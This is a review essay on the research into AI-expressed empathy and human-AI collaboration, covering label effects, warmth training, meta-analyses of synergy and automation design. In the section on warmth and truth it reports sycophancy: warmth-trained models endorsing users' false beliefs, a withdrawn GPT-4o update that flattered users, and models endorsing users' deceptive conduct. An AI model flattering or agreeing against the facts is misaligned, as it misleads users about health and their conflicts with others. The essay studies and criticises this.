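*In praise of empathic AI*, published by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues in February 2024, examines when the *expression* of empathy helps the person who receives it, rather than whether machines can really empathise. People cry over characters they know are fictional, so perhaps they can also take comfort from sympathy they know is simulated.

They pointed out that human empathy also has faults. People tire of empathising, empathise more with their own group than with strangers, and may treat others unfairly to benefit someone they feel for. In the researchers' informal tests, ChatGPT did none of these things. The comparison slightly favours ChatGPT, because a short test with invented cases wouldn't reveal every bias. But the advantage is real for someone who is lonely at three in the morning or belongs to a group that the local doctor dislikes.

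Inzlicht and colleagues say clearly what could prove them wrong. Most early studies asked bystanders to judge the machines' replies, so the people who receive them might not feel comforted. People might get so used to tireless sympathy that their friends seem inadequate, and end up lonelier. They might also leave sympathy to machines and lose the habit themselves. A company could use its chatbot's sympathy to manipulate users, and unconditional sympathy could encourage someone to go on treating a partner badly. Inzlicht and colleagues also insist that users should know they are talking to a machine, because comfort that works only by deceiving people is dishonest.

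This position and the constitutive one are compatible. A machine could help a patient without feeling anything for her, as a good book might. The two sides disagree about whether patients who know they are dealing with a machine benefit as much, and whether the practice harms them or others in the long run.

### Comparing the replies

Early evidence concerned the quality of machines' written replies. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer the public, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals, who didn't know which answer was which, preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of 585 judgements and rated them more empathetic. But ChatGPT's answers were much longer, the doctors were volunteers answering strangers, and no patients took part in the comparison.

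In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) gave the humans a better chance. They wrote ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. Ten online workers replied to each, and the researchers kept the replies of the five most compassionate workers. For the later studies, they used replies from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers used all five.

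Across four studies, 556 people then read pairs of replies, one from a human and one from GPT-4. They rated how compassionate each reply was and chose the better one. In every study they favoured GPT-4's replies, including over those from the crisis volunteers, and they still did when they knew which reply came from a machine.

The crisis volunteers normally help people by telephone, where they can hear a caller's voice and respond to it, so a single written reply doesn't show them at their best. The readers were also judging sympathy for someone else's troubles. The study shows that GPT-4 could write a more compassionate-sounding message than trained people, but not that a distressed caller would be better off with it.

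People may also feel more empathy than they express. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 people tried to support a language model that played someone with a realistic problem at home or at work. Across 2,904 conversations, they reported feeling empathy but consistently failed to put it into words. Personal feedback from an AI coach improved their messages significantly, without making them all sound alike. So a rating of a message is a poor guide to the feeling behind it, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

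AI replies may also succeed partly because they follow a reliable formula, as the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) suggests. In the Association for Psychological Science article *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong says that AI has "learned all the right things to say", and its replies resemble what counselling courses teach. A formula can still help; doctors, for example, learn set ways to break bad news because improvising often goes badly.

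### The same words under two labels

Researchers can separate the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its supposed source by giving everyone AI-written replies and telling some people that a human wrote them. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, did this in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds, supposedly while an AI or another participant wrote a reply, but GPT-4 wrote all the replies.

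People who thought a human had replied rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. In the first study, this *label effect* was 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought a human had replied would have given the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect held for short and long replies, longer waits and different language models. It came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care rather than understanding.

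Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a class project at Stanford. The effect persisted, at 0.47 standard deviations among 272 people. The label clearly lowered ratings of affective empathy and concern, but the difference for cognitive empathy was small enough to be chance. A student project of this size can't show that the effect has grown, but it gives no sign that better models are removing it.

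The label effect is evidence of a relational limit, but that limit reduces the value of a machine's reply without eliminating it. In 2024, Yidan Yin and colleagues varied both who wrote a reply and whether it was labelled as human or AI. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but an AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, people felt about as heard by AI as by humans.

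Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine a painful situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Participants then picked a reply from one of two decks, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". In later studies, the human replies included those from the Toronto crisis volunteers, and participants asked for replies about their own lives.

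According to *The AI empathy paradox*, a summary on Inzlicht's website, people chose the human deck over the AI 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher in quality and said they felt more heard by them. They also thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies. This is a problem for Perry's original argument, although a reader who credits a machine with effort may only mean that the reply was thorough. People rated only the replies they chose, so those who liked AI contributed more of its ratings.

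Participants in studies by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot could have answered immediately, according to *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), a summary from BFHU, the Hebrew University's British supporters.

People mark the machine down mainly for shared feeling and care, which it probably lacks, and much less for understanding, which it may well have. Someone who doubts a machine that claims to share her grief is making a sensible judgement rather than showing prejudice. To that extent, the relational limit results from people's beliefs about a constitutive one.

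Those beliefs can change. Tagesson and Stenseke cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers told people that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. People who expected it to care found it more empathetic, and the difference was larger with a more sophisticated system. Growing up with AI companions might have a similar effect. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether the new beliefs are true, since a company could also weaken the label effect by persuading its users that its chatbot loves them.

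If everyone uses AI to write condolences, people may start to doubt the sincere ones. In studies by Rubin and colleagues, participants rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. Zhao didn't find a clear effect of this kind, perhaps because her sample was smaller or because people are getting used to such help.

### After the first conversation

A single reply on a screen is very different from months of support. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) studied emotional support from AI after minor everyday upsets. They acknowledge that they measured its effects immediately and don't know how long these last or whether their findings apply to serious troubles.

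In one of a few longer experiments, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot trained for therapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Over four weeks, those who used it improved significantly more than those on a waiting list, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. They knew it was a machine, so this is some evidence against the prediction that informed patients wouldn't benefit. But the trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist or separate the effect of its warmth from that of its exercises.

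Research on older online programmes suggests that a programme and a therapist may help patients in different ways. Rubin and colleagues describe a programme in which a therapist guided patients through the material. Patients' relationship with the programme predicted how much their symptoms improved, and their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they kept going. If this holds more widely, Montemayor and colleagues may be right that human concern helps patients stick to a treatment, even if a machine can deliver it.

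Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, with different voices and topics of conversation. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier at the end, to depend on it more and to spend less time with others. This resembles the harm that Inzlicht and colleagues feared, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more.

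### Warmth and telling people the truth

Most of these studies measure how a reply makes people feel, which is a poor test of concern. People may rate a friend who recommends seeing a doctor about a mole lower than one who says it's nothing. If expressing concern were the same as having it, a model trained to sound more caring should also look after its users better, or at least no worse.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested this with five models. The researchers told a program to make ordinary AI replies warmer by comforting users and validating their feelings, but to keep every fact unchanged. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies. This taught the models a warmer manner without deliberately teaching them anything false.

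The warmer models' error rates were about 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. For example, they would be more likely to agree with someone who wrote that she was feeling low and thought antibiotics would cure her cold. Models trained in the same way to sound cold didn't get worse like this, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result. One plausible explanation is that warmth and agreement often go together in human writing, and the models learned both.

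Developers can produce the same fault by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users and endorse almost anything they proposed. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. People like being agreed with, so a model trained on their immediate reactions will learn to agree with them.

Flattery can also affect how users treat other people. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated those replies as better and trusted that AI more. Inzlicht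 and colleagues had warned of this risk, which would not have been visible from the ratings alone.

These results show that training a model to express concern doesn't produce the practical side of concern, the tendency to act for someone's good, and can weaken it. They don't show that a machine can't have this tendency. Developers could train for it more directly, for example by rewarding replies that users still approve of a month later, or by penalising comforting answers that are false. People flatter each other too, and a friend who says something unwelcome risks an argument. A chatbot has no friendship to lose, but if its developers train it on users' ratings, unwelcome honesty can lower those ratings, and so far chatbots have often learned to tell users what they want to hear.

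## What happens when people and AI systems work together

An assistant that agrees with everything its user says can't catch her mistakes. She may enjoy working with it and still write a worse report than she would have alone. To find out, somebody has to check the report, and preferably compare it with what she and the assistant would each have written separately.

*Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, and *synergy* means that the two together do better than either alone. A shopkeeper who adds up bills more accurately with a calculator than in her head gets augmentation but not synergy, because she doesn't make the calculator's sums any more accurate. Norman claims that people and machines can't truly collaborate. If he is right, we should expect little synergy, but there could still be plenty of augmentation, since any good tool provides it.

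### Two averages

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled the results of 420 papers in which people did a task with generative AI and researchers scored the outcome. The table shows their results from October 2026 alongside those of their 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI.

| Comparison | Results pooled in 2026 | g in 2026 (95% confidence interval) | g in 2024 |
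|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | −0.23 |

The measure g, or Hedges' g, puts results from different tests on one scale:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and the full formula also includes a slight correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score 5.3 points more than people alone, but 3.5 points less than either the person or the AI alone, whichever scores better. When lower scores are better, as with the time a task takes, the researchers reverse the sign.

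AI helped people on average, but people with AI did worse than the stronger partner alone. The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is more convincing. The 2024 figure for synergy lies within the 2026 interval, so we can't conclude that human-AI pairs have become worse.

Only 54 of the experiments scored the AI alone, while 451 contributed to the first average. Researchers who test the AI alone may choose tasks that suit it, so the two averages could describe different kinds of work. Results also varied widely within each comparison, and sampling error explains less than a tenth of that variation, so a hospital can't use either average to predict results on its own wards.

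The second comparison may also be slightly too strict, because it uses whichever partner scored higher in each experiment, and that score may be partly luck. If we toss two fair coins 20 times each, the higher count will average about 11 heads rather than 10. For the first comparison, reported gains were larger in smaller experiments, perhaps because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Excluding outliers reduced the synergy loss, but only to −0.20.

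The best predictor of how much AI helped was which partner did better alone. People gained a lot from an AI that was stronger than them, but not from a weaker one. This happened mostly in decision tasks, where AI did better than people. In creation tasks, people and AI performed more alike. The 2024 analysis found the opposite pattern for synergy. Pairs beat both partners when the person was stronger, but fell short when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of the field, also describes losses in decision-making and gains in content creation.

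People gained more from working with an AI when it explained its answers. Augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI divided the labour, for example by taking different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as descriptive. They tested each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap, so an experiment that divided the labour may also have used an easier task or more experienced participants.

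AI agents also did most of the meta-analysis. OpenAI's models searched 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and included 420 after trying to read the full papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Claude Fable 5.1, from a different company, checked other samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is encouraging, but even if almost one paper in ten had errors, a sample of 30 could show none, and two AI models may overlook the same mistake.

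### Why a good adviser is hard to improve on

Simple arithmetic shows that a lack of synergy between people and machines can arise even when nothing is wrong with how they communicate, so it doesn't by itself prove a mismatch.

Suppose a doctor makes the final decision after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that the doctor keeps, and s the share of its wrong answers that she corrects. Then:

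team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × s

Suppose, using invented figures, that a person working alone is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 85% of the time. When they work together, the person keeps 90% of the AI's right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 850 right, and the person keeps 765 of those answers. The AI gets the other 150 wrong, and the person corrects 45. Together they are right in 810 cases, or 81%. This is 11 percentage points better than the person alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone, because the person replaces 85 right answers with wrong ones and corrects only 45 wrong ones.

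To beat the AI, the doctor has to correct more answers than she spoils. A better AI makes fewer mistakes for her to correct, so she has to make fewer mistakes of her own to beat it. The figures in the table are for a doctor who still corrects 30% of the AI's wrong answers.

| AI's accuracy | Its mistakes in 1,000 cases | Mistakes she corrects | Share of its right answers she must keep to break even |
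|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 87.1% |
| 85% | 150 | 45 | 94.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 15 | 98.4% |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 99.7% |

With the 95% AI, the doctor must keep more than about 98% of its right answers for the pair to have any synergy. If developers improve a model and its users keep working exactly as before, synergy can disappear even though the collaboration is no worse. The better AI still raises the doctor's accuracy, which fits the finding that people gain most from an AI stronger than they are.

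She can barely tell when the AI is wrong. She is right 81% of the time, only slightly more than the 80% she would get by following the AI in a random two-thirds of cases and using her own judgement in the rest.

The calculation is the same when the adviser is human. If a junior doctor overrides a more accurate consultant too often, the pair does worse than the consultant alone, even if they trained together and understand each other perfectly. So a person and an AI system can lack synergy without any social mismatch between them. A mismatch could still be a cause, because an adviser's mistakes are harder to notice when it communicates badly. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

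### When doctors overrule the machine

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turned this reasoning into formal conditions. They consider decisions with two possible answers, in which the person and the AI each give an answer before somebody makes the final decision. The first condition, *human correction*, is that when the two disagree and the final decision matches the person's answer, the person is right more often than not. *Algorithmic correction* is the same requirement for final decisions that match the AI's answer.

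The proof is short if the final decision always follows an answer that the person and the AI agree on. The pair then differs from the AI only when it sides with the person in a disagreement, so it beats the AI exactly when the person is usually right in those cases. Likewise, it beats the person exactly when the AI is usually right in the disagreements where the pair sides with the AI. Synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold.

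Campagner and colleagues examined seven medical studies. Doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and made a final decision. The last two columns show the number of disagreements in which the doctor kept her original answer.

| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Kept a right answer against a wrong AI | Kept a wrong answer against a right AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
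| Heart rhythm (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Synergy appeared in the last three studies, where doctors successfully corrected the AI. The doctors in these studies started out at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the spinal study, they sometimes changed an answer they had initially shared with the AI, but their good corrections outweighed the harm this caused.

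In the four failures, Campagner and colleagues counted 1,339 times when doctors kept a wrong answer against a right AI, but only 169 when they abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The doctors lost far more by trusting themselves too much than by trusting the AI too much. This suggests a different explanation from the paper's own, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The result may partly reflect the procedure, because people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI rather than a working product.

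The knee and colorectal studies show why correcting many of an AI's mistakes isn't enough if people also reject too many of its right answers. The radiologists in the knee study corrected 66% of their AI's mistakes but kept only 80% of its right answers. The endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions corrected 42% of their AI's mistakes and kept 95% of its right answers, and only they achieved synergy.

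### Learning when to doubt

To learn when an adviser is unreliable, we normally need to find out afterwards whether its advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included any feedback on outcomes. A typical participant attended one session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases.

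Average synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, average synergy was 0.30, but that estimate comes from only 24 results, and the true value could be zero or below. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31, clearly below zero.

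This makes sense if an explanation is persuasive whether or not the answer is right. A doctor who reads a plausible explanation of why a shadow is harmless has one more reason to agree with the AI. If she later finds out which shadows were tumours, she can learn which kinds of explanation to distrust. The 2026 finding that explanations are associated with greater augmentation doesn't contradict this, since people can do better with a strong AI than they would alone and still accept its avoidable mistakes.

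Berger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Feedback is also harder to get outside the laboratory. A recruiter, for example, never finds out how the candidates she rejected would have performed. Still, if brief experiments with people new to a system underestimate what they could achieve after months of using it, some of the missing synergy is due to the design of the experiments rather than to the people or the AI.

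Some people also work better with AI than others, and they are not simply the people who are best at the task. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people and separated their ability to solve problems alone from their ability to solve them with AI. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 23. They call this gain synergy, but this report calls a gain over people working alone augmentation.

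A user with a good theory of mind may realise that the model lacks information, such as which country she lives in or what she has already tried, and provide it. The quality of the model's replies also varied with how much of this perspective-taking users did from moment to moment. If this explanation is right, understanding depends partly on the person, and pairs can improve even if the machine doesn't. But the study didn't experimentally vary people's theory of mind, and people with a better one may just write clearer instructions.

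*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) uses a stricter definition of "synergy". It separates information that only one partner has, information that both have, and information that exists only when their knowledge is combined, which is synergy. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch on each floor, and two people each know the position of a different switch. Neither can tell alone whether the light is on, but together they can. A doctor and an AI could do better together than either does alone without this kind of synergy, because each knows about different cases.

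Riedl and Rosas stress that identical partners can contribute only redundant information. They describe an experiment in which AI agents worked in groups of ten. Each agent proposed a number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target, learning only whether the sum was too high or too low. Agents told to think about what the others might do took on stable, complementary roles. Groups performed better only when their members both differed and pursued the same goal. On this account, some mismatch between people and machines is useful, as long as they can coordinate.

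### Experiments at work

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023, they reported that on realistic tasks such as inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

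The researchers had also designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to recommend one of a company's brands for investment, using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed how the figures should be read. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose correctly, but using it lowered the rate to between 60% and 70%. The 60% figure came from consultants who had received some training in how to use the model. Neither the consultants nor the model could reliably tell that this task was different from the others.

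Dell'Acqua and another team later studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble who worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without it scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37, and pairs with AI 0.39. By this measure, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague barely raised the average score of people who had AI, though pairs with AI produced more of the very best ideas.

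In a preprint released in 2025, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had 2,310 people create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. People who worked with AI produced 60% more per worker and wrote better text, while pairs of people produced better images. A human pair counts as two workers, so one person with AI didn't necessarily make more advertisements than two people did. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, where they received about five million views, those from both kinds of team did about equally well.

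These experiments test augmentation or compare an AI teammate with a human one, so their main results don't measure synergy. They do make it hard to argue that a machine must share a past with someone to be useful to them in open-ended work. But being useful on one task doesn't establish that the person should rely on the machine for the next, as the consultants discovered.

### Full automation, or none

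In the 2006 lecture, Norman advised designers to automate a job completely or leave it to people. He was happy with fuel injection and anti-skid brakes, which work so well that drivers don't have to think about them. He objected to systems that take over and then stop working. Honda's lane-keeping system, for example, supplied only 80% of the steering force needed to return a drifting car to its lane. Norman understood the reasoning, since drivers would stop paying attention if the car always corrected itself. But if the driver didn't steer, the system beeped, and if the driver still didn't respond, it switched itself off at what looked like the most dangerous moment.

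The evidence for this advice is mixed. If an AI does better alone than with a person, letting it work alone is an obvious option, at least where the task stays the same and mistakes are tolerable. But using no automation would deprive people of the gains in the first average. Much ordinary use of AI falls between Norman's two extremes, such as when someone asks for a draft and rewrites half of it. His evidence was also one-sided, because he collected accidents involving partial automation and didn't count the accidents it had prevented.

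Norman softened this advice minutes later, when he agreed with an audience member that he wasn't really demanding all or nothing. He wanted people to keep using automation that was good most of the time, as long as they stayed aware of what it was doing. He wanted the automation to keep them aware through natural background signals rather than constant announcements. No one needs a manual to understand parking sensors that beep faster as the car approaches a wall, or a control stick that vibrates when an aircraft is about to stall.

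The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* illustrates why a display needs to show when its information has become less reliable. According to Norman, about an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, its antenna came loose and it lost its satellite signal. The radar map went on showing the ship as a neat dot, as precise as before. The crew even found a buoy at the expected time and angle, but it was the wrong buoy. Nobody was hurt when the ship ran aground, and the repairs cost $7 million.

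Norman proposes dropping digits as the position estimate gets worse. The hundredths of a minute would disappear as soon as the satellite signal did, and the minutes might disappear after ten hours. The dot on the map would become a region that must contain the ship. The crew would not have to read a warning, because the change would look odd.

He found the same false precision in a landing at Chicago's Midway airport in December 2005, when an airliner ran off the runway and killed a child in a car. The pilots' landing calculator had shown them stopping with 500 feet to spare on a "wet" runway. It would have shown 30 feet for a "very wet" one. Both figures were based on guesses about the aircraft's weight, speed and point of touchdown, but the calculator gave them to the nearest foot. A range might have shown the pilots that they could run out of runway.

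In the invented medical example, showing the AI's uncertainty could produce synergy. Suppose the 85% AI marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and these include 100 of its 150 mistakes. The doctor accepts the other 800 answers, of which 750 are right. If she is right on 70% of the doubtful cases, she gets 140 of them right. Together they reach 89%, although neither has become better at diagnosis. The gain would shrink if the doubtful cases were harder for her too, as they might be, and it would vanish if she were right on only half of them.

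### Machines that people can observe and redirect

David Woods, who debated the "asymmetry hypothesis" with Norman, wanted automation to do more than give good warnings. In 2002, he and Klaus Christoffersen asked for machines with *observability*, so that people can see what the machine is doing and is about to do, and *directability*, so that they can change its course without switching it off. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed this idea into *coactive design*, which starts from what each partner needs from the other.

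Johnson and colleagues criticise a popular scale of automation derived from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1, the person does everything, and at level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Designers used the scale to choose how independent a machine should be. Johnson and colleagues object that it leaves out how a change in one part of the work affects the rest.

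Suppose a computer lists possible actions, waits until a person asks it to choose one, and then seeks her approval. A designer could save time by having it choose without being asked. The scale would record this only as more autonomy. But the person can no longer steer the choice before the computer makes it, which reduces directability, and she may not see the options it rejected, which reduces observability. In coactive design, the designer writes down these dependencies before deciding whether the time saved is worthwhile. For the *Royal Majesty*, the list might have included that the crew needed to know where a position came from and that the navigation system depended on someone noticing a loose cable.

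Some of the dependencies are optional. A colleague can finish a job without mentioning that he is running late or that it has started to rain, but telling the others helps them. Johnson and colleagues suspect that such small acts of support distinguish great teams from good ones. This is close to the Basic Compact, under which partners agree to keep each other informed. The value of such support makes complete independence a poor goal, just as a person who could do every job alone but couldn't work with anyone would fit badly into most workplaces.

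The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US military, reaches similar conclusions. Its committee expects no advantage from human-AI teams unless people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. The report also discusses the view of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that calling machines "teammates" raises false expectations and that designers should build "supertools" under human control. The committee keeps the word "team" but says members don't have to be equals or work in the same way. Military teams already include animals, and a search dog doesn't need to look for survivors the way a person would. Norman, who also compared cooperation with machines to working with animals, might have accepted such a team.

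The two schools agree about observability more than their slogans suggest. Near the end of the lecture, Norman said he wanted to know a system's assumptions, what it was about to do, how close it was to its limit and what his alternatives were. That list also fits Woods's views. The tile-puzzle study, in which pairs did better when one partner could see the other's progress, gives some experimental support for observability.

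They differ more over directability. A vibrating stick gives the pilot information but no way to send any back. Norman's support for such signals seems odd, since he complained that his car left him nothing to do but obey, and it makes sense only because he thought real communication was out of reach. People can now redirect an assistant in ordinary language, so there is less reason to settle for one-way signals, although a vibration will still serve a driver better than a conversation when he has half a second to react.

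The finding that division of labour goes with better results is compatible with both Norman's view and that of Johnson and colleagues. It fits Norman's because each partner can do its own part without negotiating over every step. Johnson and colleagues deny that people and machines can simply divide up the work, but their reason is that dividing it creates new dependencies, such as deciding who takes an unusual case and how the parts will fit together. In the example with 200 doubtful answers, the division succeeds only because the AI flags the cases that need the doctor. The pooled experiments show that the partners divided the work, but they don't measure how well the partners handled these dependencies.

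The finding is also correlational, and a result like the one for synergy (p = 0.031) can turn up by chance when researchers test many features. Jobs that divide neatly may just be easier to do well together. To choose between the two kinds of advice, researchers would have to give similar people the same task and the same AI, and separately vary whether they split the work, whether they can see how uncertain the AI is, and whether they can redirect it before it finishes.
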